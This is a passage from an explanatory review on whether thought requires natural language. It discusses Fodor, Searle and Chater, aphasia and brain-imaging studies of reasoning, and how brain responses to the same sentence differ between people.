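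Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, goes further than Asoulin and argues that creating a thought is the same as putting it into language. He is replying to Fedorenko and colleagues, who argue from brain damage and brain scans that people can reason without their language system. Watumull objects that they define neither "language" nor "thought", and that their tests measure performance, the use of language, rather than competence, the underlying knowledge. He draws an analogy with reading. Some people with normal language cannot read, which he takes as evidence of a problem with using language rather than of a separate faculty that evolved for reading.

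Watumull similarly thinks that people who report no inner voice may be using language without noticing. He compares them to Bertrand Russell. The philosopher Karl Popper, whose own manuscripts were full of corrections, once looked at one of Russell's that ran for many pages without any. Popper guessed that Russell had tried out almost as many formulations as Popper himself did, only faster and perhaps unconsciously.

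Competence does differ from performance, since a man with laryngitis still knows English. But if a patient can neither produce nor understand a sentence and still solves problems, Watumull's thesis can hold only if the patient's knowledge of language still supports reasoning while no longer supporting speaking, writing or understanding. That is possible, but it needs independent evidence. Watumull instead appeals to introspection, and writes that no experiment could falsify what it shows about articulating and creating thoughts. This conflicts with his own point, made when he discusses people who hear no inner voice, that introspection is fallible.

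His argument also depends much on his definitions. He counts musical notes and numbers as possible elements of "language" in the broad sense, and he describes the faculty that combines them as effectively a language of thought. By "thought" he means proposing and criticising ideas. These definitions make it much easier to find language in all thought, but they also make his thesis compatible with the claim that people think in something other than English.

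Watumull's most persuasive example is a long passage from Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Darwin reasons that if living things vary and struggle to survive, then some variations will probably help their owners, who will tend to survive and have similar offspring. Watumull says that no mind without language could think this, and it is hard to imagine anyone keeping track of so many conditions without words. *Language and Thought* (2025) offers a more moderate explanation, that language makes some inferences much more tractable. Language would then help people reason without being what the reasoning consists of, just as a pencil helps people multiply six-digit numbers. This explanation is compatible with the view of Fedorenko and colleagues that no form of thought tested so far requires language.

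### Fodor's inner code

Jerry Fodor agreed with Churchland that people do not think in English, but he held that they think in something rather like it, an innate language of thought. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, lists Fodor's reasons for denying that this language is a spoken one. Animals and infants think without a spoken language. A child learning a first language also has to form guesses about it, and needs some medium to form them in. If the child had to learn that medium too, they would need another to learn it in, and so on without end.

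Fodor's reasons for thinking that the code resembles a language concern the way thoughts are related to one another:

1. Anyone who can think that Anna loves Ben can also think that Ben loves Anna.
2. There is no fixed limit to the new thoughts a person can form. One can think that Anna loves Ben, that Carl believes that Anna loves Ben, that Dora doubts that Carl believes it, and so on.
3. The best explanation of both facts is that thoughts are built from reusable parts according to rules, as sentences are.
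4. Therefore, people probably think in a code with sentence-like structure.

Philosophers call the first fact systematicity and the second productivity. Phrases memorised from a phrasebook have neither. A tourist who has learned the Hungarian for "The dog bit the man" as a single string of sounds can't use it to say that the man bit the dog. People's thoughts don't seem to be isolated from one another as the tourist's phrases are.

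The best reply is that other representations, such as maps, also have reusable parts. Anyone who can draw a map with the church north of the school can also draw one with the school north of the church, and can keep adding places. But a map has no subject or verb, and no obvious way to show that the church is either north or south of the school. So systematicity supports the view that thoughts have parts but does not settle how the parts combine. Productivity is also somewhat idealised, because most people lose track after a few levels of one person doubting that another believes something.

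Researchers still disagree about the evidence for the language-of-thought hypothesis. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *The best game in town*, argue that the hypothesis has re-emerged across the cognitive sciences, and propose six features of a language of thought that they expect to occur together. Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, accepts that some non-linguistic systems have some of these features, but disputes that all six occur together in thought without language. Another commentary, *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, says that people's behaviour can be compatible with a language of thought even if the hypothesis is a poor way to understand their thinking.

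Fodor's view would limit how much is lost when people speak. Asoulin reports that Fodor thought learning English means learning which sentences go with which thoughts, so "there are cats" is the standard way to express the thought that there are cats. If a speaker had a thousand thoughts and voiced only one, the other 999 would also have sentence-like structure, and she could perhaps go on to say them. Churchland's picture of internal states as solids doesn't imply that she could put the rest into words.

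### Saying whatever one means

John Searle's book *Speech Acts*, published in 1969, contains the best-known version of expressibility. Searle held that for anything a speaker can mean, some possible expression states it exactly. He knew that people often fail to find the words. His reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. When a speaker can't say what she means, either she doesn't know the right words or her language doesn't have them.
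2. She could learn the words, and her language could acquire new ones.
3. Therefore, she could in principle say whatever she means.

Searle's principle covers only what a speaker means, which is far less than everything in her brain. He also conceded that an exact expression may not produce the effects she wants in listeners, such as poetic ones, and that other people may not understand it. So someone can accept both his principle and Churchland's claim that a sentence leaves out most of the speaker's internal state.

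The obvious objection is that people can't put some of what they mean into words, however hard they try. Watumull replies that when people call something impossible to express, they mean that it is difficult. He says we may struggle to describe the clarity of Mozart's music, but we have come close and can always get closer. He adds that we could only know that a thought was inexpressible because we could say so. But we could keep getting closer to a thought without ever fully expressing it. And saying that a thought is inexpressible only identifies it, as the phrase "the combination to my safe" identifies a number without stating it.

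A mathematical argument seems to refute expressibility. Every sentence is a finite string of characters from a finite alphabet, so one could in principle list all possible sentences in an endless sequence, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Mathematicians call a collection that can be listed in such a sequence countable.

The mathematician Georg Cantor's diagonal method shows that the possible lengths between one and two metres are not countable. From the list of sentences, we can pick out those that name a length in this range, write each length as an endless decimal, and then construct a new length. Its first decimal place is 6 if the first length on the list has a 5 there, and 5 otherwise. Its second decimal place depends on the second length in the same way, and so on. If the list began 1.414, 1.500 and 1.335, the new length would begin 1.556. It differs from every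 length on the list in at least one place, so no sentence names it.

If people can think about every such length, some thoughts have no sentence. But there are several problems with applying this to thought.

A speaker can hold up a stick and say, "It was this long." The same four words express a different length with each stick, so we can't count the things people can say by counting sentences. Someone holding a paint sample can use "this shade" in the same way. The method requires a suitable object that the listener can see, and no one can point to a colour in someone else's memory.

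New vocabulary can also provide a name for the missing length. The recipe for constructing that length seems to describe it, a puzzle that the French mathematician Jules Richard raised in 1905. The usual solution is that the recipe relies on a complete account of which sentences name which lengths, and a language cannot contain such an account of itself. A richer language can contain that account and name the missing length, though it will miss others. So although no single language names every length, each length may have a name in some possible language, which is all Searle's principle requires, because he allows languages to grow.

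The most serious problem is that people do not think with unlimited precision. Someone who can tell lengths apart to the nearest millimetre has about a thousand alternatives between one and two metres, and a tape measure has a number for each. Two brain states that differ only in the thirtieth decimal place would hardly be two different thoughts, even though the brain may pass through a continuum of physical states. And if Fodor was right that thoughts are finite strings in an inner code, they are countable, as sentences are.

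The argument still fails if it relies on large finite numbers. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10 quadrillion four-word strings, about a hundred times as many as Churchland's 95 trillion faces. There are enough strings for every face, but people lack a shared code that assigns the strings to faces.

This also shows how weak Searle's principle is, since a thought may be expressible in principle even if no actual listener can understand it. If a man coins the word "blim" for exactly how he feels this morning, his feeling now has an expression, but his wife learns nothing from hearing it.

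### Chater's flat mind

In *The Mind Is Flat*, published in 2018, the British psychologist Nick Chater rejects an assumption that most people on both sides share, that a store of beliefs and motives lies behind what people say. He thinks that the brain improvises them when someone asks, or when a person asks themselves. He compares real people to characters in novels. It makes no sense to look for Anna Karenina's true motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote, and Chater thinks that the search for a real person's hidden motives is similarly misguided. His argument is roughly this:

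1. People feel that they have a rich and detailed inner world, and that they consult it when they answer questions.
2. Where researchers can check this feeling, they find that much of the detail is missing until someone asks for it.
3. Therefore, the brain probably also makes up beliefs and motives as it needs them.

In one of Chater's examples, from experiments on reading, a computer tracks the reader's eyes and replaces all the text with x's except for a small window that moves with the gaze. If the window extends about fifteen letters to the right and a few to the left, people read almost normally and have the impression of a full page of text. Chater also asks his readers to picture a tiger and then say which way the stripes run on its legs. People whose image seemed complete often find that they don't know. He also cites experiments in which people confidently give false explanations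 of their own choices, and the failure of early artificial intelligence researchers to get experts to state the knowledge behind their decisions.

The reading experiments are good evidence that people overestimate how much they take in at any one moment, but they provide little evidence about what people have stored. A reader who sees fifteen letters at a time may still remember the plot of the previous two hundred pages. The tiger example shows that a mental image can feel more detailed than it is, so we should be cautious about claims that thoughts are too rich for words.

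The failure to get experts to state their knowledge fits Chater's view, but it fits Polanyi's and Churchland's equally well. If a doctor's knowledge consists of skills or patterns that are unlike sentences, she will struggle to state it, however much she knows. The failure is evidence against the view that knowledge is stored as ready-made sentences, which neither Polanyi nor Churchland held.

Improvisation also depends on what a person has already learned, and Chater accepts this. He thinks the brain builds each new thought from traces of earlier ones, through complicated processes that people are unaware of, but he does not call those processes thoughts. Anyone who counts unconscious judging and reasoning as thinking can accept much of his account and still conclude that thought far exceeds what people say.

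The improvisation also can't be entirely free. When Marti and colleagues asked people to compare finches with whales and penguins, each person usually gave the same answer the second time, even though people often disagreed with one another. Something fairly stable in each person must be guiding the answers, even if it is not a stored belief about finches and penguins.

Suppose a man says that he left his job because he was bored. If Chater is right, he may have had no definite motive for this explanation to match, whereas most views assume that he had a real motive, which the explanation either matches or doesn't. His explanation could still be a useful guide to his behaviour, because he is likely to remember it and use it the next time he has to explain himself or choose a job.

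## Whether reasoning uses the brain's language areas

Aphasia studies and brain scans both suggest that much reasoning happens without the language network. In July 2026, a team from MIT, University College London and elsewhere published a detailed test of this for formal logic.

### What damage and scans can show

Studies of people with brain damage test whether reasoning requires language, while brain scans show whether the language network becomes more active during reasoning. An area can be active without being needed. Many people move their lips when they count coins, and a scan would pick up the areas that control the lips, but someone with numb lips can still count. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) note in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* that fMRI cannot reliably separate the regions that are active during a task from those that the task requires.

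Studies of patients with brain injuries and scans of healthy people make up for each other's weaknesses. An injured brain may do a familiar task in a new way, so a patient's success does not show how healthy people do the task. Researchers need scans for that. Scans can miss weak or brief activity, but if a patient succeeds without language, any language activity the scans missed in healthy people was not essential to the task.

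The evidence from patients is mixed. Several studies, three of them by Baldo and colleagues, found that people with worse aphasia also tend to do worse on certain tests of reasoning and problem solving. This would be expected if reasoning used language, but also if the two merely relied on neighbouring brain areas, because a single injury would often damage both. One patient who has lost language but still reasons well is enough to show that reasoning does not depend on language.

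A stroke damages whatever tissue loses its blood supply, and the language areas have close neighbours that do other work. A patient who loses both language and reasoning may therefore have damage to tissue that both abilities use, or to separate areas that lie close together. Neurologists call it a dissociation when a patient loses one ability and keeps the other. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because only the second explanation, separate areas, allows it.

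Fedorenko and colleagues point to people who reason poorly after brain damage but seem to have full command of their language, and to genetic conditions such as Williams syndrome, in which people have some degree of intellectual disability but close to typical language. These cases count against the objections that language is simply more fragile than reasoning, or that the reasoning tests were easier than the language tests. They also show that good language does not guarantee good reasoning.

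### The earlier evidence

Rosemary Varley, now at University College London, has studied reasoning in people with severe aphasia for more than twenty years. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested whether exact calculation relies on the words and grammar of a language, as some researchers had claimed. They studied three men with large injuries to the left half of the brain. The men had great difficulty speaking and understanding speech, but Science News' *Math minus Grammar* reports that they kept a firm grasp of mathematics. They could still carry out complex operations on written numerals.

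Varley and Michael Siegal had earlier studied a patient who had lost the use of grammar but could still reason about causes and about other people's minds. In one test, a familiar container held something unexpected, and the patient understood that a newcomer would expect the usual contents. The patient therefore seems to have kept the concept of belief, which Davidson tied to language, after losing most language. Davidson could reply that the patient had acquired the concept and language together.

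Fedorenko and colleagues collected many more cases in their 2024 review. Some people with severe aphasia can still plan ahead, solve scientific problems, find their way around and judge how objects and events are related. In healthy people, the language network is largely inactive when they do demanding memory tasks, read computer code or think about what someone else believes, just as it is when they do arithmetic.

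Logic was harder to test because logical problems usually come in sentences. Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, scanned people making two kinds of inference. For logical inferences, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from a premise. For linguistic inferences, they judged whether two sentences described the same event, such as "Ann gave the book to Ben" and "It was Ben that Ann gave the book to." For both, the researchers subtracted the activity they saw when participants only judged whether the sentences were grammatical. Logical inference alone activated two areas in the frontal lobes, and linguistic inference alone activated the classic language areas in the left hemisphere. Both also activated a set of frontal and parietal areas.

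This was only a partial separation, and later work made it harder to interpret. Language tasks like this one also activate areas that respond to mental effort of any kind, so the difference between the two tasks may partly be a difference in effort. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* (Coetzee and colleagues, 2023) addressed the same question with magnetic stimulation, which briefly disturbs one part of a healthy brain. The 2026 study counts its results as agreeing with Monti's, but Mole and colleagues caution that such stimulation may affect more than the intended spot.

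### Number lists, patterns and syllogisms

In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of healthy adults and tested two men with severe aphasia. They wanted tasks that require reasoning but few or no words.

The main task used lists of numbers to test inductive reasoning, which goes from examples to a general rule. A participant might see the list 5, 7 turn into 7, 5, 7 and have to find the rule. The rule might copy the last number to the front, or it might make the list symmetrical around its first number. If the next list is 8, 6, 3, the first rule gives 3, 8, 6, 3 and the second gives 3, 6, 8, 6, 3. The participant writes an answer, learns whether it was right and tries again with another list. Other rules added 2 to every number, removed repeats, or moved the first three numbers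 to the end.

In another task, participants in the scanner saw four geometric patterns and picked the one that broke the rule. The easy version showed, for example, three identical shapes and one different shape, which people can spot without much reasoning. The patients took a similar standard intelligence test, in which they chose one of five pictures to complete a set.

The healthy adults also judged syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. This is deductive reasoning, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. An easy syllogism might be "If the cup is full, it is not blue; the cup is full; so it is not blue." A harder one might be "If the cup is full, it is not blue; the cup is blue; so it is not full." Both take the same amount of reading, but the second requires working backwards, and participants found such problems harder. Subtracting the brain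 activity for easy syllogisms from the activity for hard ones therefore removes most of the activity due to reading and leaves the activity due to deduction. Half the problems had invented words such as "tep" in place of the key words.

Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults. Of these, 17 did the number lists and the patterns, and 23 did the syllogisms. The exact location of the language network varies from person to person, so the researchers located it in each participant by finding the areas that responded more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. Then they measured how those areas responded to the reasoning tasks. In the table, the p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found.

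| Comparison | Extra response in the language network (% signal change) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences rather than nonwords | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Working out a rule rather than applying a known one | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard rather than easy syllogisms | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard rather than easy patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Working out a rule raised activity in the language network, but only a sixth as much as reading sentences did. The network's total response was about 0.40 while people searched for a rule, lower than the 0.74 when they read nonwords. Some people may have put a rule into words after finding it ("oh, backwards"), but the study could not detect this. The figure for patterns is too small to distinguish from chance, but with 17 participants the study could easily have missed a slight effect. So the scans are good evidence against heavy use of the language network and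 weaker evidence against any use.

### S.A. and G.S.

The two patients, S.A. and G.S., were 78 and 50 years old. One had lost his language to a stroke and the other to a subdural empyema, a collection of pus between the brain and its outer covering. S.A. had lived with aphasia for about 33 years and G.S. for about two. Both had extensive damage to the language network.

They scored at or near chance on several grammar tests. They had marked difficulty with sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin", where either could have splashed the other. Someone who knows only the words can guess who did what in "The diver opened the tin", but needs grammar to tell whether the diver or the dolphin did the splashing.

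The men did the number task on paper. The researchers moved on to a new rule after four correct answers in a row. S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from a comparison group of 40 people without brain damage. (The paper describes S.A. as completing three sets of ten rules but reports results for only 25.) On the patterns, S.A. got 25 out of 30 and G.S. got 26, both well above the average for their ages. The scans of healthy people suggest that the men's success was not just an adaptation to injury.

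### The areas that did respond

Low activity in the language network would mean little if the tasks had not activated any brain areas, so Kean and colleagues also examined the multiple demand network. This is a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain that become active in many kinds of difficult task. Damage to it tends to lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The researchers located the network by having participants keep track of four or eight squares in a grid and finding the areas that were more active with eight.

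The multiple demand network responded strongly when people searched for rules and when they solved hard patterns. To the researchers' surprise, it did not respond more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones. A whole-brain search found several other frontal and parietal areas that did. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, a 2025 preprint from the same group, describes a network of frontal areas that is separate from both the language network and the multiple demand network. It responds during deduction and induction, and when people solve pattern puzzles, multiply and divide. Together, the two papers suggest that finding a rule draws on both the multiple demand network and the newly described one, while judging a syllogism relies mainly on the newly described one.

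Evidence from a much larger group of patients also puts some reasoning outside the language areas, though in a somewhat different place. Mole and colleagues tested 247 people with damage to one part of the brain. The tests included analogies between sets of numbers, and questions with no definite answer, such as whether Diane is smarter than Heather if Sarah is smarter than both. People with damage to the right frontal lobe did worse on both than people with damage to the left frontal lobe. The same right frontal network mattered for a well-known test that uses patterns. The language network is usually on the left, so this fits Kean and colleagues' conclusion.

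The two halves of the brain did not differ in this way on questions that had a definite answer. Mole and colleagues also cite two smaller studies in which left frontal damage impaired deductions of that kind. Those findings might reflect a role for language, but the left frontal lobe also contains other areas, including half of the multiple demand network's frontal part. It is less clear which areas carry out deduction than which mostly do not.

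### Two patients and what they had lost

Kean and colleagues acknowledge that two patients is a very small sample. But one person who clearly reasons without language would be enough to refute the claim that nobody can. Aphasia this severe is also rare, and patients with milder aphasia would provide weaker evidence because they might be reasoning with what remains of their language network.

Single cases can mislead in other ways. A person's brain may have been unusual before the injury, with language spread across both sides. This is less likely here because both men were right-handed, and they would presumably have lost less language if the right side had been able to take it over. A person may also find new ways of solving problems after the injury. S.A. had three decades to do so, but G.S. had only two years and solved a larger share of the rules.

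On the patterns, S.A. scored 2.3 standard deviations above the average for his age and G.S. scored 1.8 above, which would put them in roughly the top 1% and the top 4%. They may have scored even higher before their severe brain injuries, and comparing them with ordinary people of their age would not reveal such a loss. The results therefore show that people can reason very well without grammar, but they don't rule out that losing it weakened these two men's reasoning.

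The two men with severe aphasia were also not tested on deduction alone. They did not attempt the syllogisms, because they would have had to read them, and the patterns require people to guess at a rule as well as rule out wrong answers. Fedorenko and colleagues list formal logic among the abilities that other people with severe aphasia have kept, but Kean and colleagues agree that researchers still need wordless tests of pure deduction.

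The tests also don't rule out some role for single words. They show most clearly that the men had lost grammar, which matters for the view that reasoning borrows its structure from sentences. Someone who thinks a few isolated words are enough to support reasoning could reply that the men still had some.

### Language that a scan could miss

Inner speech might be too brief for fMRI to detect. A person working on a number list could think "backwards" for half a second, and the signal would be lost in the average for the whole task. Kean and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for such moments with electrodes inside the skull. Even if these moments exist, S.A. and G.S. show that they aren't essential for finding the rules. Brief inner speech might still make a healthy person faster or more accurate, and some psychologists have looked for such effects by giving people a competing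 speech task while they think.

The syllogisms have the opposite problem, because they obviously involve language. Even the easy ones activated the language network about as strongly as reading ordinary sentences did. Monti and Osherson, in *Logic, language and the brain*, propose that the reader uses language only at the start of a deduction, to turn the sentences into some non-verbal form, and then reasons with that form. This would explain why the language network did not respond more strongly to harder deductions.

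The results with invented words suggest something similar. Language areas normally respond less to nonsense sentences than to real ones, but they responded just as much to syllogisms about teps as to those about blocks. Kean and colleagues suspect that participants ignored the meanings and treated all these words like *x* and *y* in algebra.

The language network barely responded to the number lists and the patterns. These contained no sentences, so reading could not have driven the network close to its limit and hidden a further response.

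In *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) argue that people sometimes use words to solve puzzles that contain no words. They scanned 18 people who had used Japanese Sign Language from birth, 12 of them deaf. In one task participants chose the picture that completed a short story, and in another they chose the piece that completed a larger picture. The story task produced more activity than the picture task in several areas, including left frontal areas linked to language. Some of the same areas were active when participants followed a story in sign language. Tasks using sequences of diagrams and analogies between objects also involved left frontal areas. Hino and colleagues conclude that reasoning and language share three systems, which deal with embedding one structure in another, relations between things, and events.

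These results conflict with those of Kean and colleagues, but they do not show that the signers reasoned in sign language. The extra activity may come from understanding events, since a story has characters and causes and a missing piece of a picture does not. Hino and colleagues also fitted their participants' brains to a common template. Language areas sit right beside areas with other functions, and their location varies from person to person, so combining many brains can make two neighbouring areas look like one. The shared systems may also not be specifically linguistic. Fodor's language of thought, which is not a natural language such as Japanese, would also require thinking of one thing as related to another.

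Drijvers, Small and Skipper raise a more basic objection in a letter to *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*. They argue that language involves many regions across the brain, that these regions change with the context, and that researchers overlook them by subtracting one condition from another and averaging the results. If so, the language network could be quiet while other regions processed language. Fedorenko and two colleagues published a reply in 2025. Kean and colleagues note that the same network also appears without subtraction, when researchers look for areas whose activity rises and falls together.

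A better answer is that S.A. and G.S. could not use whatever other regions take part in language to understand a sentence saying that a diver had splashed a dolphin. One can still call those regions linguistic, just as Watumull can say that such patients keep a knowledge of language they cannot use, but then reasoning with language need not mean reasoning with anything like English sentences.

### People who had language when they learned to reason

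S.A. and G.S. spoke normally until their forties, so they may have needed language to learn to reason, but not to keep reasoning once they had learned. No study of adults who lose their language can rule this out, as Kean and colleagues say. Science News made much the same point about Varley's three men and arithmetic.

People who never had a language would be a better test. Fedorenko and colleagues discuss deaf children whose hearing parents do not know how to sign, some of whom spend years with little or no language. The lack of language harms many aspects of their thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics, work out chains of causes and acquire a rich knowledge of the world. Their difficulties are hard to interpret, because a child without language also misses most of what other people could have told them.

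*Brain function in language and associated networks in non- or minimally verbal children* draws the opposite conclusion from autistic children who speak little or not at all. The paper argues that these children come closest to showing what a human mind is like without language, and that researchers who separate language from thought have ignored them. Some of them score normally on non-verbal intelligence tests, but according to the paper their understanding of meaning never reaches normal levels, even on non-verbal tests designed for them.

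The complaint that this debate has neglected these children is fair. But autism affects much more than language, so the same underlying cause may impair both their speech and their understanding. The children with normal non-verbal scores are also some evidence that reasoning is separate from language, at least the kind of reasoning that Kean and colleagues tested with patterns. Language could be important for acquiring a broad understanding of the world without being important for solving puzzles about shapes.

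### What languages seem to be designed for

If reasoning does not need the language network, language may mainly serve another purpose. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that this purpose is communication, and they draw much of their evidence from the world's languages rather than from the brain. A good code for communication should be easy to produce, understand and learn, and should still work with some noise. They find these properties at every level of language. Common words tend to be short, for example, and systems of words for relatives efficiently balance precision with having few words to learn. Simplifying one of these systems much usually makes it less informative.

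Their most detailed example is word order. In the sentence "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", each word except the main verb depends on another word. If the distance between neighbouring words is counted as 1, the distances between these pairs add up to 13. They add up to 15 with Japanese word order, and to 20 and 22 with two mixed orders that hardly any language uses. Long distances make sentences harder to say and to understand. In a study of 37 languages, the real distances were shorter than they would be if the words were in random order.

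Chomsky has cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not primarily for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues use it to argue the opposite. Thoughts do not seem to be ambiguous. A woman who says "I'll meet you at the bank" knows whether she means the river or the building, and if her listener knows too, she doesn't need to specify. Ambiguity lets people reuse short words and leave out what the listener can fill in. In such cases, a sentence is a summary of a more specific thought.

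This is good evidence that communication has shaped languages, but weaker evidence about whether people also think in them, because something well suited to one purpose can still serve another. Children count on their fingers, for example, though fingers did not evolve for arithmetic. Fedorenko and colleagues concede that some of the same features could have other explanations. Short distances between related words, for instance, would also help someone talking silently to herself.

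### Rules that G.S. could draw

For particular kinds of thinking, such as arithmetic, finding rules and completing patterns, the evidence from patients and scans supports the first section's format claim, that thinking does not use the format of a natural language. The evidence does not show what format people use instead. Kean and colleagues mention several possibilities, including mental pictures of the situation, templates drawn from past experience, and abstract symbols that combine like the instructions in a computer program. The last is close to Fodor's view. Kean and colleagues have shown only that certain reasoning happens mostly outside the areas that process language, though their title could suggest that they have found a language of thought.

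The rules that the men worked out in these studies can be put into words, even though the men could not do so themselves. Each rule takes only a few words of English, and the researchers could write each one as a short program. G.S. could not have explained his rules in sentences, but he could draw them. One of his sketches showed that the numbers had to be reversed, and another that each number should be followed by its position in the list. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that the patients also used gestures.

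So silence is an unreliable sign of what someone is thinking. The MIT article notes that people with aphasia may still play chess or run the family's finances, while others mistake their difficulty communicating for difficulty thinking. A doctor or relative who judged G.S. by his sentences would have badly underestimated him.

Healthy people can say how they solved a problem, and they may use words while solving it, for instance to remember an intermediate result. But if the reasoning happens mostly outside the language network, then to explain it the brain has to translate it into words or put together an account afterwards. A translation can be accurate, as G.S.'s drawings were, but it can also be wrong without the speaker noticing.

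## How far the brain activity behind the same sentence differs between people

In Churchland's view, the same sentence can correspond to different brain states in two people. This is hard to test because any two brains differ in size, folding and blood supply, regardless of what the two people are thinking.

### Three words in three brains

An fMRI image divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. The activity levels of all the voxels in an area form its response pattern. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, argue that the brain represents language in patterns spread over many cells, each of which responds to a mixture of things. On this view, we can learn little from a single cell and need to look at which patterns are similar to each other.

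Researchers can therefore compare the distances between patterns instead of comparing brains voxel by voxel. In an example with invented numbers, three people read the words "dog", "wolf" and "chair" while a scanner records just two voxels in each brain.

| | Maria | Paul | Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to "dog" (voxel 1, voxel 2) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Response to "wolf" | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 5 |
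| Response to "chair" | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Distance from "dog" to "wolf" | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Distance from "dog" to "chair" | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Distance from "wolf" to "chair" | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Compared voxel by voxel, Paul's brain activity is much more like Nina's than Maria's. But the distances between his activity patterns for the three words are the same as Maria's. For both of them, "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "chair". For Nina, "dog" is closer to "chair", perhaps because she thinks of both as things found in a house. A table of such distances is called a dissimilarity matrix. For 200 sentences, it contains 19,900 distances.

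The other common method is to align one person's state space with another's. If we swap Paul's two voxels, his patterns become identical to Maria's. No swap or rotation can do this for Nina, because these operations don't change the distances between her patterns. But if we also allow stretching and skewing, we can make even Nina's three points match Maria's exactly. An alignment can create agreement that wasn't there, so researchers have to test it on items they didn't use to build it. In *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues (2018) developed models of how voxels respond to meaning, and these models carry over from one person to another.

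### What eight listeners had in common

Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A two-dimensional space of linguistic representations shared across individuals*, looked for shared structure in brain responses to single sentences. Eight fluent English speakers in a high-resolution scanner heard 200 six-word sentences three times each, such as "They finished eating their chicken dumplings." The researchers summarised seven people's responses as a small number of components. Each component gives every sentence a score, and each voxel's response is a weighted sum of the scores. For the eighth person, they set each voxel's weights using most of the sentences and predicted its responses to the rest. They repeated this process, leaving out each person in turn.

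Predictions were best with two components. The first reflects how hard a sentence is to process. Sentences that scored high on it took other people longer to read, and people thought they were less likely to encounter such sentences. The second reflects how abstract the meaning is. Together the two components accounted for 29% of the explainable variation by one calculation and 34% by another, or about 32% on average.

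The listeners' brain responses were also somewhat similar in location. Nearly all of the areas most selective for language responded more to difficult, abstract sentences. Part of the left temporal lobe usually associated with vision responded more to concrete ones, possibly because the listeners were picturing what the sentences described.

Two components are not enough to understand a sentence. Tuckute and colleagues point out that "My skin feels like melting wax" and "Water drips from the exhaust pipe" have similar scores on both.

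### The other two thirds

Tuckute and colleagues attribute the remaining two thirds to differences between individuals, which they suggest may partly reflect meanings shaped by each person's experience. Other explanations are also possible.

Their analysis accounts well for measurement noise. A voxel's response to the same sentence changes from one hearing to the next, so even a perfect model could have predicted only about 41% of the variation they measured. The two components predicted about 12% of the variation, which is 29% of the predictable part. Much of the remaining 88% is noise, so it can't all be attributed to differences between people.

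This analysis also relies less on anatomy than many studies do. Each voxel has its own weights, so the analysis doesn't assume that the same location has the same function in every brain.

The scanner's resolution is a bigger problem, because its voxels were 1.8 millimetres wide. If cells that respond to animals and cells that respond to tools are finely mixed, most of the difference between them cancels out within a voxel, and what remains depends on where the voxel's edges fall. Two brains could then represent animals and tools in the same way and still look different in the scans. fMRI also misses how the response to a sentence develops from word to word.

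Some of the sentences may have been too open to interpretation. Tuckute and colleagues mention "As if that would impress anyone", which two listeners could imagine in completely different situations. The listeners also had different backgrounds. Six of the eight also spoke a language other than English, and three were not native English speakers, though they had heard English before the age of six. Brain activity might have differed less in a more uniform group.

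More material might also have revealed more common structure. In 2016 Alexander Huth and colleagues had people listen to long stories and found that, across listeners, similar brain areas responded most strongly to particular kinds of meaning, such as social or numerical ones. Tuckute and colleagues think the results differ because Huth's team started from a statistical model of word meanings, and because stories involve more of the brain than isolated sentences do. A weak third component could also be shared across people but go undetected with only 200 sentences, because each added component makes the model's predictions less stable.

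The sentence about the exhaust pipe is the clearest evidence that the other two thirds can't all be private meaning. Presumably all eight listeners understood that it was about water and a pipe, and that the other sentence was about skin. The two shared components hardly distinguish these sentences, so the difference must lie in activity that the analysis counted as individual, or that the scanner or the analysis missed. Either way, the listeners shared a meaning for which the researchers found no shared pattern, perhaps because their brains encode the same information differently.

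### One story and many listeners

Janice Chen and colleagues (2017) had people watch part of the television series *Sherlock* in a scanner and then retell it aloud. Different people had similar patterns of brain activity for the same scene, both while they watched it and while they described it. In another 2017 study, Asieh Zadbood and colleagues played a spoken retelling to people who had not seen the programme. The listeners' patterns for a scene resembled those of people who had watched it, so words alone had reproduced part of the viewers' brain activity.

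Two people's brain activity may also look alike simply because both are following a film. To rule this out, researchers check whether the patterns for the same scene match better than those for different scenes. *Shared memories of event details in the human brain* describes a strict version, which subtracts the average similarity between different scenes of the same event. The remaining similarity is specific to the scene, but a scene contains many details, so two viewers could both represent "the detective meets his future flatmate" and disagree about whether the detective is charming.

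Much of this similarity occurs in the default mode network, a set of brain areas active when people follow stories or remember events. Kim, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Natural language processing captures memory content associated with shared neural patterns*, examined scans of 24 people who watched two cartoons and then recounted them. They used a computer program to compare the accounts, and report that shared patterns of brain activity were associated with what people remembered.

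Some differences between listeners are also meaningful. *Neural signatures associated with temporal compression in the verbal retelling* describes a 2017 experiment by Yaara Yeshurun and colleagues in which people heard the same ambiguous story after reading one of two introductions. A one-paragraph introduction was enough to divide their brain responses into two groups. Because the story was the same, the difference must have come from how people interpreted it.

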